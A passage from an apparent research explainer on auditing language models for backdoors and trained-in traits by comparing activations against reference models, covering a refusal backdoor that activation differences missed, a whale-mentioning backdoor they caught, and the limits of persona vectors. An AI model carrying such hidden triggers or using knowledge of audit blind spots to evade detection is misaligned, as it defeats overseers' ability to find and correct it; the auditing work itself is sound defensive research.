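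Activation differences missed this backdoor, with no refusal word ranking higher than 1,540th out of about 72,600. They did much better on a backdoor that made the model bring up whales. The best decoding method ranked a whale word second, although the model didn't mention whales without the trigger. No method ranked whale words high for the control.

A copy of the model trained on harmless documents can be a flawed reference. If those documents contain a mild form of the behaviour, subtracting the copy's activations removes part of the behaviour's signal. A control trained to refuse may refuse more firmly than the original model did, which makes it closer to an opposite reference than a neutral one. Training runs also vary randomly, so subtracting a single copy adds noise, much as using a single resampled value does in ablation. Averaging over several copies reduces this noise.

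An auditor who has all the models doesn't need to choose, because the differences between successive models add up to the whole change:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{audited} - \text{pretrained} ={}& (\text{audited} - \text{harmless copy})\\
&+ (\text{harmless copy} - \text{previous chat})\\
&+ (\text{previous chat} - \text{pretrained})
\end{aligned}$$

In the example, the headings appear only in the second difference and the added flattery only in the third. The one unit of flattery from pretraining appears in none of them, so the auditor still has to test the model's behaviour directly.

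### When earlier versions are not available

Outside auditors rarely have this choice, because a developer may publish a pretrained model and a finished chat model but not the versions in between. Minder and colleagues tested this case on five sets of false facts in two model families, subtracting the pretrained model instead of the chat model. The trace was weaker, but the agent's grades didn't change significantly. This is encouraging for narrow fine-tuning, which leaves a trace strong enough to stand out from everything chat training did. A behaviour that developed gradually during chat training probably wouldn't stand out.

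If the developer has published only the finished model, another developer's model is a poor reference because the two models' activations have unrelated coordinates. The auditor can compare their outputs if they share a vocabulary, but the comparison will reflect every difference in their training, not just the part the auditor cares about.

The remaining option is to find the reference inside the model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) audits open-weight models this way, building persona vectors for 53 traits from each model's own responses and then steering with them. This can show how easily a model takes on a trait, but not whether training added it. It also tends to miss traits that are hard to suppress. If a model flatters users even when told not to, flattery appears on both sides of the subtraction and partly cancels, so the traits that training has fixed most firmly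 have the shortest vectors.

Developers could close much of this gap by giving auditors the earlier versions under a confidentiality agreement. Developers would also have to supply the harmless copy, because matching the format of the training data requires knowledge of that data.
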